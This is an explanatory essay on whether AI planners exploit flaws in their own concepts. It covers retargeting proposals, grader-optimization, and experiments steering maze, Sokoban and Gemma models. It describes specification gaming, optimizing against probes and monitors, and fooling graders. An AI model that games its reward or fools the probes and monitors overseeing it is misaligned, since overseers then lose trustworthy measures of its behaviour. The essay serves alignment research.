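# Can toy-agent experiments show whether frontier models' planners exploit their own concepts?

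## What would it mean for a planner to exploit its own concept?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a modern system, a neural network, by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until it behaves satisfactorily, so its goals are encoded in the weights, where they are hard to find, rather than written out in code. Training also gives the network internal representations of things in the world, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, can locate some of them. Several alignment proposals would find the model's own representation of, say, what its user intends, and make the model plan toward that. But a representation that is good enough for recognizing something may not be good enough for planning.

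Suppose an agent runs a materials laboratory, and its developers have set it to maximize its own concept of "diamond". The agent predicts the outcome of each plan it considers and uses the concept to score that outcome. Pressing carbon at high temperature would yield 40 diamonds, so that plan scores 40. Buying a second press would raise both the yield and the score to 70. The agent then considers coating glass beads with a film that scatters light in a peculiar pattern. The beads contain no diamond, but the pattern activates the concept far more strongly than any real diamond does, so the plan scores 900 and the agent carries it out.

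A concept is an internal representation that a model uses to track some property of the world. The planner is whatever process inside the model proposes plans, compares them and selects one. The planner exploits a concept when it selects a plan because the plan scores highly on that concept, although the plan lacks the property the concept stands for. Let V(p) be the number of diamonds that plan p yields, C(p) the score the concept gives it, and E(p) = C(p) − V(p) the error. E is zero for both of the pressing plans. It is 900 for the beads, and the planner selects them only because of that error. The definition requires the high score to cause the choice, since an agent can also end up without diamonds for several more ordinary reasons.

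### The property, the concept and the probe

"Diamond" can refer to three things here, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the property of being a crystal of carbon, which a chemist can check for. The second is the agent's concept, a pattern of activity in its network. The third, if a researcher has trained one, is a probe, a small classifier that reads the concept from the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs). The probe is outside the agent, which would plan the same way without it.

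Errors can arise between the concept and the world, or between the probe and the concept. The glass beads are an example of the first kind, because they activate the agent's diamond concept even though they aren't diamonds. A perfectly accurate probe would therefore output "diamond". The second kind can arise when a researcher searches for activations that maximize the probe's output. The search may push the activations in a direction that affects the probe but not the planner, so that the probe outputs "diamond" although the agent's concept hasn't changed. This flaw in the probe tells us little by itself about what the planner would do with the concept.

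The researcher's procedure in that case is an outside optimizer, meaning any procedure other than the model's own planner that pushes a score upward. Gradient ascent makes many small adjustments in the direction that raises the score, reinforcement learning trains on rewards, and best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. Outside optimizers are much easier to run than a test of the planner itself, but their results are only indirect evidence about the planner.

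To tell whether a plan has the property, we need a ground-truth measure that depends on neither the concept nor the probe. A chemical assay is enough for diamonds, but it is much less clear what would work for "what the user intends".

### Wentworth's proposal

The question has practical point because of a specific proposal. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, starts from a complaint about other alignment schemes, whose proponents tend to add that everything would go better with great interpretability tools. If the tools were that good, he argues, developers could use them to align the system directly. His recipe has three steps:

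1. Identify the model's internal concept for the alignment target, such as the user's intention, human values or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction).
2. Identify the internal search process by which the model finds its plans.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches on the concept from step 1.

The last of these, retargeting, means changing a trained model's internals so that its planner pursues a chosen concept. In the laboratory, the developers would find the agent's representation of diamonds, find its planner, and connect the two.

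The recipe needs two assumptions. One is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning from the same environment arrive at much the same concepts, because some summaries of that environment are more useful than others. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), an annual statement of Wentworth's research programme, illustrates this with gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Soon the only quantities that still help to predict anything are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all do best to track those. If "diamond" or "what the user intends" is a summary of this sort, a capable network has probably learned it. One commenter on the post objects that concepts like love and humour may depend on the architecture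 of the human mind, and so come less naturally to an AI than energy or volume.

The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the model, one that accepts many different goals. Whether large models contain one is in dispute. Wentworth's follow-up essay, *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, gives the example of a path-finding algorithm, which takes any start and end point on a map. Such a search can also call itself on smaller problems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. This complicates step 3, because a model may be running many searches at once, each with its own subgoal. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests retargeting only the outermost call and leaving the model free to set subgoals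 beneath it. Our agent's top-level goal would be fixed as "diamonds", but it could still search for a supplier of presses.

Wentworth acknowledges several difficulties. Identifying the concept will probably be more like composing the target in the model's internal language than picking it from a list. Developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still forming, or the system might become misaligned before they act. They will need experiments to learn which targets a model can express, and he guesses that "user intention" is more likely to be expressible than "human values". He regards these as fairly straightforward details. More seriously, he does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Someone still has to choose the right target, a problem researchers call outer alignment, and with a system that powerful a slightly wrong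 target would be fatal. The system must also handle changes in the concepts it uses to represent the world, or the target may stop working.

Either assumption may also fail. He replies that a failure of natural abstraction would undermine many rival schemes as well as his own, and that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous. If both hold, he claims, retargeting eliminates the problem of inner alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the objective its developers chose. Retargeting the search is the second step of the plan in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), and it was still part of his plan at the end of 2025.

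None of these concessions quite isolates the case of the glass beads. If natural abstraction holds, the agent has a concept that matches diamonds across the situations it learned from. Retargeting then makes this concept the target of a search that can go beyond those situations. The proposal therefore needs a robust concept, one that still tracks its property on plans selected for scoring highly on it. This is a stronger requirement than matching on typical plans, and neither assumption, as Wentworth states it, guarantees that the concept will meet it.

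### Would the planner find the flaw?

On one view, a planner will exploit its own concept, given enough search. Choosing the plan with the highest C means choosing partly for a high V and partly for a high E. If E is small for every plan, this does little harm. If a few plans have an enormous E, a wide enough search will find one of them, and the planner will choose it over every plan whose high C reflects a high V. Decision theorists call a mild form of this the optimizer's curse: the option with the best estimate is, on average, overestimated. The usual remedy is to discount very high estimates, based on how noisy the estimates are and how good the options generally turn out to be. But this relies on further estimates, and a wide search will favour plans for which those are wrong too.

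The Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a measure and its target when something optimizes the measure. Search strength is how far a search shifts the choice of plans away from what the agent would pick without it. An agent that compares a million assorted uses of the laboratory has much more search strength than one that compares three ways of running its press, and is the one likely to find the beads.

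A planner can exploit its own concept without any part of the agent being hostile. In a common reinforcement learning design, one network suggests actions, another predicts their consequences, and a value network scores the results. The agent predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and carries out the one with the best score. Each component works as intended, but together they search for inputs that the value network scores abnormally high.

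Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also uses the example of an AI meant to make diamonds, accepts this reasoning for one agent design but denies that it applies to another. In 2022 he coined the term grader-optimization for designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor optimizes mainly or only for the grader's output. Such an actor has good reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a comparably intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. A grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or petting dogs, seemed to him as exploitable as a grader for human values, and he took this as a sign that the problem lies in the design rather than the goals.

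His illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She might get him to care about her evaluation of how hard he works, or about working hard itself. At first the choice makes no visible difference. But as the boy who cares about her evaluation gets smarter, he notices that his model of her gives slightly better marks to days he spends near the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush. Eventually he searches for whatever argument or pattern of scribbles makes that model give the highest score. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use these tricks, because they don't involve working hard.

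The same contrast applies to diamonds. On this account, an agent cares about diamonds if its decisions about what to think and do depend on its predictions about diamonds. Suppose our agent considers searching through every conceivable plan for the one its concept rates highest. If it knows something about how it works, it can predict that the search will find a plan that looks good but produces few diamonds. So it skips the search and goes back to improving the press. Turner has sketched a planner of this kind in code. It starts from the plan of doing nothing, draws five modifications at a time from a model that generates plausible ones, and accepts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. The planner uses its evaluation to choose among these modifications, but doesn't search for the plan with the highest possible evaluation.

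Turner maintains that such an agent can be fooled, but that it makes these errors by accident and does not seek them out. A correspondent gave him the example of a hard-working boy who reads some popular neuroscience, asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible, and dies. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake, and that he would be overrating the plan. Somebody hostile could also feed the boy misleading observations. One of an agent's motives might even lead it to frame a plan so that it appeals to another motive, as when an agent with a taste for luxury justifies buying a golden laptop on the grounds that the purchase stimulates the economy.

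One good objection to this is that self-knowledge does not help with an error that the agent cannot recognize as an error. If its concept counts the coated beads as diamonds, it will see the beads as an easy way to get diamonds, and being wary of plans that would tamper with its judgement will not lead it to rule out using them. A defender of Turner's position answered that the part of the agent that generates plans learned from plans that led to real diamonds, so it will seldom propose fakes. Similarly, he argued, if you draw 10,000 pictures from a generative model of faces and keep the five that a flawed face classifier rates highest, they will still be faces. But no experiment supported his answer, and it holds only while the generator's plans stay close to those it learned from. An agent inventive enough to be useful may propose fakes as readily as anything else.

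Another critic doubted that the two designs differ much in what they demand of developers, because training an agent to care about diamonds already requires evaluating plans accurately enough to reward the right ones. The objection seems right about how hard it is to build such an agent, but it doesn't show how a planner that already has an imperfect concept would behave, which is the question here.

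For a retargeted planner, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Turner considers an agent that searches over all plans for the one that most strongly activates its own, fairly humanlike concept of a diamond. He expects it to make things that activate the concept but are not particularly diamonds. So if retargeting produces a planner that maximizes a concept's activation, as in the laboratory example, the two views agree that it would make such things. They disagree about an agent that pursues diamonds and keeps the rest of its mind intact, including its habits about which plans to consider and its knowledge that its judgement is fallible. Wentworth's third step is only to point the search at a representation, which could describe either kind of agent.

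### Other ways to end up without diamonds

Suppose the developers mislocate the concept and connect the planner to "expensive gemstone", so the agent buys rubies. The planner is pursuing the wrong concept, but the concept itself is working correctly, because rubies are expensive gemstones. The mistake shows up even without strong search, so the developers would have found it by looking at a few ordinary plans.

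The boundary between exploiting a concept and having a different concept is soft. Someone could say that the agent with the beads has a flawless concept of "diamonds, or beads with a certain film", and nothing in the network obviously refutes this. A workable convention is that a concept stands for diamonds if it tracks them across the plans an agent would consider without much selection, and that the planner exploits the concept when it stops tracking diamonds on plans selected for their scores. Experimenters can apply this convention without settling whether it is philosophically correct.

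Plain incompetence is also different from exploitation. The press may jam, or a supplier may deliver an unfamiliar mineral that the concept scores wrongly because nothing like it occurred in training. But errors on unfamiliar inputs can raise or lower the score, and a planner that selects for high scores favours the errors that raise it. One test is therefore to compare the error on the plans the agent chose with the error on equally unfamiliar plans drawn at random. A more direct test is to lower the beads' score by hand. If the planner then goes back to pressing carbon, it chose the beads because of their score.

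Wrong forecasts are a harder case. The agent might wrongly predict that heating the beads turns them into diamond. Its concept then correctly classifies the predicted result as diamond, and the error is in the agent's model of the world. A wide search favours over-optimistic forecasts for the same reason that it favours over-generous scores. In both cases an outside observer sees a high score and a heap of glass, and has to look at what the agent predicted to tell the two failures apart.

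Finally, a planner can game an external scorer even when nothing is wrong with its own concept. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compare it to a student who copies another's homework answers to get the marks. If the developers had rewarded the agent according to an inspection camera's verdict, the agent might have shown the camera glass while its own concept correctly classified it as glass.

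One observation about incentives does carry over from external scorers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses helper models that assist in training or monitoring a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper whose output serves as its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the optimization objective, such as an interpretability tool used only for inspection. The likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit. By that reasoning, a concept is comparatively safe while the model only uses it to describe the world, and most exposed after retargeting, because the planner then optimizes the concept's score directly.

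### Why researchers turn to small worlds

To distinguish exploitation from similar behaviours, an experimenter has to change what a planner pursues and then measure what its chosen plan actually achieves. Nobody can yet do this with frontier models, the most capable current systems, because researchers cannot reliably locate the planner inside one and have no way to measure many of the targets they would most like to give it.

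Both become feasible with a toy agent, a small network trained on a narrow task such as a maze or a box-pushing puzzle. Suppose the target is a piece of cheese in a maze. The program that draws the maze records where the cheese is, which provides the ground-truth measure without extra labeling. The experimenter can edit the activations that represent the target and watch where the agent goes. If the maze is small enough, the experimenter can list every route and check whether a good plan was available when the agent took a bad one. The experimenter also controls feedback, meaning information from the world or new labels that correct the concept or the plan during optimization. For example, the experimenter can choose whether the agent finds out that the cheese was not where it went.

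The drawback of using mazes is weaker external validity, meaning that the findings are less likely to hold in other systems. A small maze offers few plans, and so few places where an error could go unnoticed. A maze agent also usually has no model of its own judgement, so it cannot decline to run a search because the search would fool it. Turner expects a reflective agent to decline such searches, so mazes can test the optimizer's curse more readily than his reply to it.

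## What have small steerable agents shown?

Researchers have steered small agents by editing their activations in two main settings: a maze containing a piece of cheese, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The edits work in both, but whether an edit could lead an agent to exploit its own concepts depends on how it steers the agent. Developers of the agent in the materials laboratory could write in a target by editing its memory to record diamonds in the next room, and it would go there to fetch them. They could instead make it maximize a concept by having its planner pick whichever plan most activates its concept of a diamond. Only the second change would give it a reason to coat glass beads. The maze and Sokoban experiments all write in a target or part of a plan, although one Sokoban result comes fairly close to maximizing a concept.

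### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese. At each step the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. During training the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations. It isn't exploitation, because the agent doesn't go to the corner due to a high score for cheese.

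To test what determines which goal the agent pursues, the researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers adjusted for the number of steps. An efficient route-finder would use only the number of steps. The agent therefore seems to respond partly to straight-line distance, and nothing in the study shows that it compares routes at all.

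A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By looking at pictures of the grids, the researchers found 11 channels that are most active where the cheese is. To check whether the network uses these channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, though evidently also a little other information.

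For the best-known result, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. Without retraining, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure how well this works, they took the direct route from the start to a target square and looked at the probability that the network gives to each correct move. For a route of t moves with probabilities π₁ to πₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

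P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Taking the root makes long and short routes comparable. On 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with channel 55 alone edited and 0.695 with all eleven channels edited. These figures are closer to a typical probability per step than to the chance of arriving. An agent with exactly 0.647 per step would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1.3% of the time, and one with 0.695 about 2.6%. It might still arrive after a detour, which the measure doesn't count. The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner, so the agent's old tendency to head there still had some influence.

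Putting real cheese on the target square steered the agent better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The 11 channels are only part of the network's concept of cheese.

Mini and colleagues also tried a cruder method. They took the agent's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracted its activations in the same maze without cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector, which roughly doubles the signal, had no effect on cheese-seeking. This result fits a signal that marks a location better than one that rates how good a location is. It's weak evidence, though, since the agent may already have been responding as strongly as it could.

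The edit to channel 55 changed what the network registered about the maze in front of it, and the agent responded roughly as it would to cheese in that place. The result looks much like the glass beads example, since the agent walks past real cheese to a spot where its concept is highly active and there is no cheese. But the researchers put the activation there before the agent moved. The agent was in effect mistaken about where the cheese was. It did not predict how active channel 55 would be at the end of each path and choose accordingly.

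The researchers reasonably call their edit retargeting, but it does less than Wentworth's third step would. The edit only changes where the cheese seems to be, and the agent still pursues cheese (though not always), whereas Wentworth's step would change which concept the planner pursues. The maze result supports the more modest claim that a trained network can contain a representation of its target that outsiders can find and edit with predictable effects.

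### A network with one route to find

In early 2023, a researcher looking for examples of networks that plan tried a different sort of maze network. It was recurrent, meaning it ran the same layers repeatedly on its own output. It had to take a picture of a maze with a start and a goal and produce a picture with the route between them painted white. Training used 9×9 mazes and stopped the network after a random number of repetitions, which favoured methods that give a good answer early. The researcher then ran it on a 33×33 maze, watched the output change over 40 repetitions, and inferred the network's method from the pictures.

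The network finds the route by a method known as dead-end filling. It first detects dead ends, the squares with walls on three sides, and gives them negative values. It gives the start and the goal positive values. These values then spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spread pauses until values have arrived from all branches but one. If they are all negative, the junction becomes negative and the spread continues down the remaining branch. If one is positive, the junction becomes positive. In the end, every blind alley is negative and only the route is left.

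The network's author accepted that it was technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two squares. But the author thought its range of goals was too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable "mesa-optimizers", trained networks that pursue goals of their own through internal reasoning.

The narrowness is also a problem for our question. Moving the goal square easily gives this network a new target, but the maze has no loops, so only one route connects the start to the goal. The network has no alternative routes to rank, and no bad plan could outscore a good one. The cheese mazes have no loops either, so the agent there can choose between destinations but has only one direct route to each. An experiment on exploitation needs a planner with several plans to choose from, which Sokoban offers.

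### Plans inside the Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small walled board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable, which makes looking ahead nearly essential.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network from 2019, plays the game well. The version that most researchers have studied passes the board through three layers, and does this three times before each move. Each pass is called a "tick", and the network keeps a memory from one tick to the next. Training is model-free, meaning the developers supply neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure, so if the network plans, it learned to do so during training.

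Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one such agent. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". For each prediction, a probe took as input only the 32 activations for a single square, and it had just 160 parameters, so it could hardly have done the planning itself. The probes predicted far better than similar probes given the raw board. Together, their predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

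These routes appear bit by bit, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The agent also drops some of them. In one level, the shortest route for a box ran through a corridor, but the box would have blocked the agent's way in. The agent's decoded plan included this route at the first tick, and over the following ticks the agent replaced it with a longer, workable one. When the researchers held the agent still for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

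The agent also solves more levels when it has extra time to think. The researchers built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box at the end. The agent solved at least half the levels with no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three extra steps to do as well when the corridor was fourteen squares long. One would expect this if the agent's search has to work back from the far end of the corridor. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their own DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches any box. About 75% of these early circles disappeared when they gave it six steps to think, so the agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to think.

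To find out whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. For each answer a probe can give, training produces a vector w, and adding w to the activations g at a square pushes the network toward representing that answer there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads into it. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, and the directional edit until the agent had made the move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. In one set of levels, the routes were paths for the agent to walk, and in the other, they were paths for it to push a box along. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and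 reflection. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights. The table gives the average success rates over five probes of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
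| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed more often than one might expect, but their success rates vary widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes is 37.9 percentage points. The box edits at layer 3 allow a clearer comparison between random and trained probes, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 2.4 points respectively. Overall, the evidence that these representations guide the agent is strong.

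The edits, though, insert part of a plan. They mark some squares as squares the agent will never use and direct it along another path. The agent takes the long route because the researchers have almost ruled out the short one, and there is no sign that the agent came to rate the long route more highly.

The concepts in this experiment are also poorly suited to studying exploitation, because they represent the agent's own future moves. If an edit makes the network represent "a box will go right from here" and the agent then pushes the box right, the representation has turned out to be correct. There is little room for a gap between score and property when the property is that the agent will do what it plans to do.

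Handmade levels might make steering look easier than it is, but Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on hard levels from a standard collection, using an agent with 1.29 million parameters. They shifted the activations only as far as needed to raise the probe's output to a chosen strength, rather than adding a fixed vector. This changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock.

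Many failures occurred where the edited plan would have had the agent push a box against a wall that the box later had to leave. When the researchers stopped editing in the middle of a level, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. These results could mean that the network evaluates plans and rejects a bad one that someone else has written in. The researchers suggest instead that the activations for the rest of the board still conflicted with the edit, because the edit changed only the square where the box or agent currently was. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

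### How the network builds a route and picks one

In the same 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, predict the value of each and choose the best. They had tried to train a probe for the value of a plan and failed. The thinking time the network needed for a level also did not correlate with the amount of searching a standard algorithm needed to solve it.

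In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network's weights in much more detail and found that the plan can be read without a probe. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 store the plan directly, and the researchers call these path channels. Many of them represent movement in one particular direction. If a "box right" channel is highly active at some square, a box that arrives there will go right. Some channels represent moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the plan can send two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

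The network builds and selects a route roughly as follows:

1. When it receives the board, it activates a few squares beside each box and each target.
2. At each tick, small 3×3 patterns of weights copy this activation to the next square along. They work forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for carrying straight on are larger than those for turning, so a path mostly turns only when it cannot continue.
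3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same patterns of weights carry these back along the path, which erases a blocked stretch and lets another branch grow.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the later steps by interfering with them. In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the blocked path survived, so the network's final plan ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of interference prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones. To test the competition between directions, they removed the weights that connect "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same main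 components, so the method isn't specific to one training run.

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The path channels partly do this. Targets contribute positive values that spread back toward the boxes, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network selects the stronger path. On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues, who had earlier been much more cautious, describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function.

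The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier paper looked for a separate number for each plan and didn't find one. The later one found that the activations that make up the plans also determine which plan wins. These activations are an unusual kind of value, though. Each move in the game costs 0.1 points of reward, so a proper value function would give a longer route a lower score, but the path channels don't represent route length at all. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects to its target in fewer ticks and then suppresses competing paths.

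The researchers made the network choose a longer route by setting its initial memory. They designed a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The memory they set already contained part of both routes, each two squares short of completion. The network extended both to the target, but the long route arrived with higher activation because the weights for continuing straight are large. It suppressed the short route, and the network chose the long one. When the researchers left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short one.

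### How near does this come to exploitation?

Of these experiments, the two-route one comes closest to showing an internal evaluation that a planner could exploit. In ordinary play, the route with the stronger activation when the network settles the competition is usually also the one with the higher reward, since short paths connect first. In the doctored level, the network picked the route with the stronger activation even though its reward was lower. As far as anyone can tell from its weights, a comparison inside the network decided the choice. Neither the maze edits nor the "never" vectors show such a comparison. The plan through the wall is a similar case, in which a false value at one square kept a route active that the box could not follow.

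Still, the researchers created both errors, by seeding the memory in one case and flipping the values at the wall in the other, whereas the laboratory agent finds the beads through its own search. The harm in the level with two routes was also slight. Six extra squares at 0.1 points each lower the score by roughly 0.6 points, compared with the 10 points for solving a level, and the box would still end up on its target.

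A further difference is that the activation reflects how firmly a route is established in the network, and carries little information about the final board. An agent that maximized a concept would predict the final board for each route and check how strongly something like "every box on a target" was active there. The Sokoban network extends paths until they meet, and nobody has found it evaluating predicted boards in this way.

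The agent also seems to stop searching once it has a workable plan. Bush and colleagues sometimes removed a wall in the middle of a level, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to it in some levels and kept its old plan in others. They guess that it treats certain plans as complete. A planner like this is badly suited to finding extreme errors in a concept, because it tends to accept the first route that connects rather than search for one with a higher score.

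Even a planner that searched for ways to exploit its concept might find none in these environments. The beads are a danger because the laboratory agent can make objects that its concept misclassifies. In the maze the agent can only walk, and in Sokoban it can only walk and push boxes. No sequence of moves turns an empty square into something that looks like cheese or a target. If the concept is accurate for every position the agent can bring about, then E(p) is zero for every available plan, and a maximizing agent would behave just like one that cared about the cheese. Finding no exploitation in such a world would therefore be weak evidence about whether the planner exploits its concept when it can.

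The Sokoban network may still make natural errors, without anyone editing its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network picks, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. In some of those levels, the route with the highest activation could be worse than another available route. The researchers list the switching as unexplained and have not tested whether high activation on a poor route causes it.

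The researchers did strengthen the planning machinery, but to help the network solve larger levels. It had learned on 10×10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 let it solve some larger levels, including a 40×40 version of a level that had defeated it. Larger factors sometimes helped, but they could also make the search break down, which is different from the planner exploiting its own concepts. In these cases the network got stuck on a wrong path, unable to backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

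## What happens when a language model is optimized against its own internal readings or judgements?

A language model has far more opportunity to exploit a concept than the maze and Sokoban agents had, because it can write almost anything, including text that seems true or well argued but isn't. Researchers can't yet retarget its planner, but they can use an outside optimizer to raise a score taken from the model, either a probe's output or a verdict the model gives in words. For the materials laboratory, this would mean rewarding the agent whenever a probe on its network outputs "diamond", and later checking what it has made.

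### A reward read from the model's activations

Language models hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact. Training them not to is expensive if someone has to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the checking with probes. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

To get labeled examples for the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found 65.5% of the nearly 5 million claims supported and 22.9% unsupported, and the rest stayed undecided. The researchers then asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the results. Only 14.7% of Gemma's corrections fixed the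 error, while 69.4% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

With probes trained on these labels, the system works like this:

1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be a hallucination.
2. If the estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate context, chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so. The researchers call this passage an intervention.
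3. During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the intervention. A reward probe scores it from the frozen copy's activations, with one probe for retractions and another for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model in training so that high-scoring interventions become more likely.

The frozen copy matters because training a model against a probe that reads its own changing activations can make the probe less accurate. Here, the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text. Some of that text could still earn an undeservedly high score by producing misleading activations in the frozen copy, much as the film on the glass beads misleads the laboratory agent.

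In testing, the researchers drew 32 interventions for each flagged claim. They found the most common action among the 32 and, from the interventions that took that action, kept the one the reward probe scored highest. They then inserted it into the answer and let Gemma continue from there. Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, and 35 came from Gemma making fewer errors once the interventions were in its answer. The other 13 came from interventions that resolved an error, minus those that spoiled a true claim.

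Applying the researchers' formula to their published results shows how much of this reduction the original model could already achieve with the same error detection. The figures are reductions in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| System | Fewer errors in the first place | Effect of inserted interventions on later text | Errors resolved directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one intervention drawn | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
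| Trained model, one intervention drawn | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained model, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The largest part of the 58% is therefore the least informative about optimization against the probe. Gemma becomes more careful once it sees corrections in its own answer, and most of that effect existed before any training. The 10 points are a side effect, since the reward probes scored only interventions, not the original answers. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not improve by saying less.

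The directly resolved errors are the relevant evidence about the probe, because the text graded there is the same kind of text that the probe rewarded. The 13 points understate the change, since inserting interventions leaves fewer later errors to resolve. When the researchers recorded the interventions without inserting them, one intervention per claim resolved about 17% of the correctly detected hallucinations before training and 52% after it. The net contribution to the overall reduction rose from about 6 points to 21. In this case, optimizing the probe's score mostly produced what the score was supposed to measure.

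### Was the probe harder to fool than to satisfy?

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. Their training curves provide limited support for this. If the model had learned to fool the probe, we would expect the reward to keep rising while Gemini's grades fell. Instead, the grades generally improved during training, and the share of errors fixed was still rising at the end.

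Selecting more strictly did no visible harm either. The researchers drew up to 256 interventions per claim from the untrained model and used the reward probes to choose among them. The share of detected errors resolved rose from 17% with a single draw to 34% with 256. (The next section converts best-of-n sampling into a measure of search strength.)

However, training stopped after 360 steps, while the model was still getting better at fixing errors. At 32,768 interventions per step, the run used nearly 12 million, which is a lot of searching by some measures. But the pressure to fool a probe is strongest when a model can no longer raise its score by actually improving, and this model had not reached that point. The researchers accept that more optimization might change the result.

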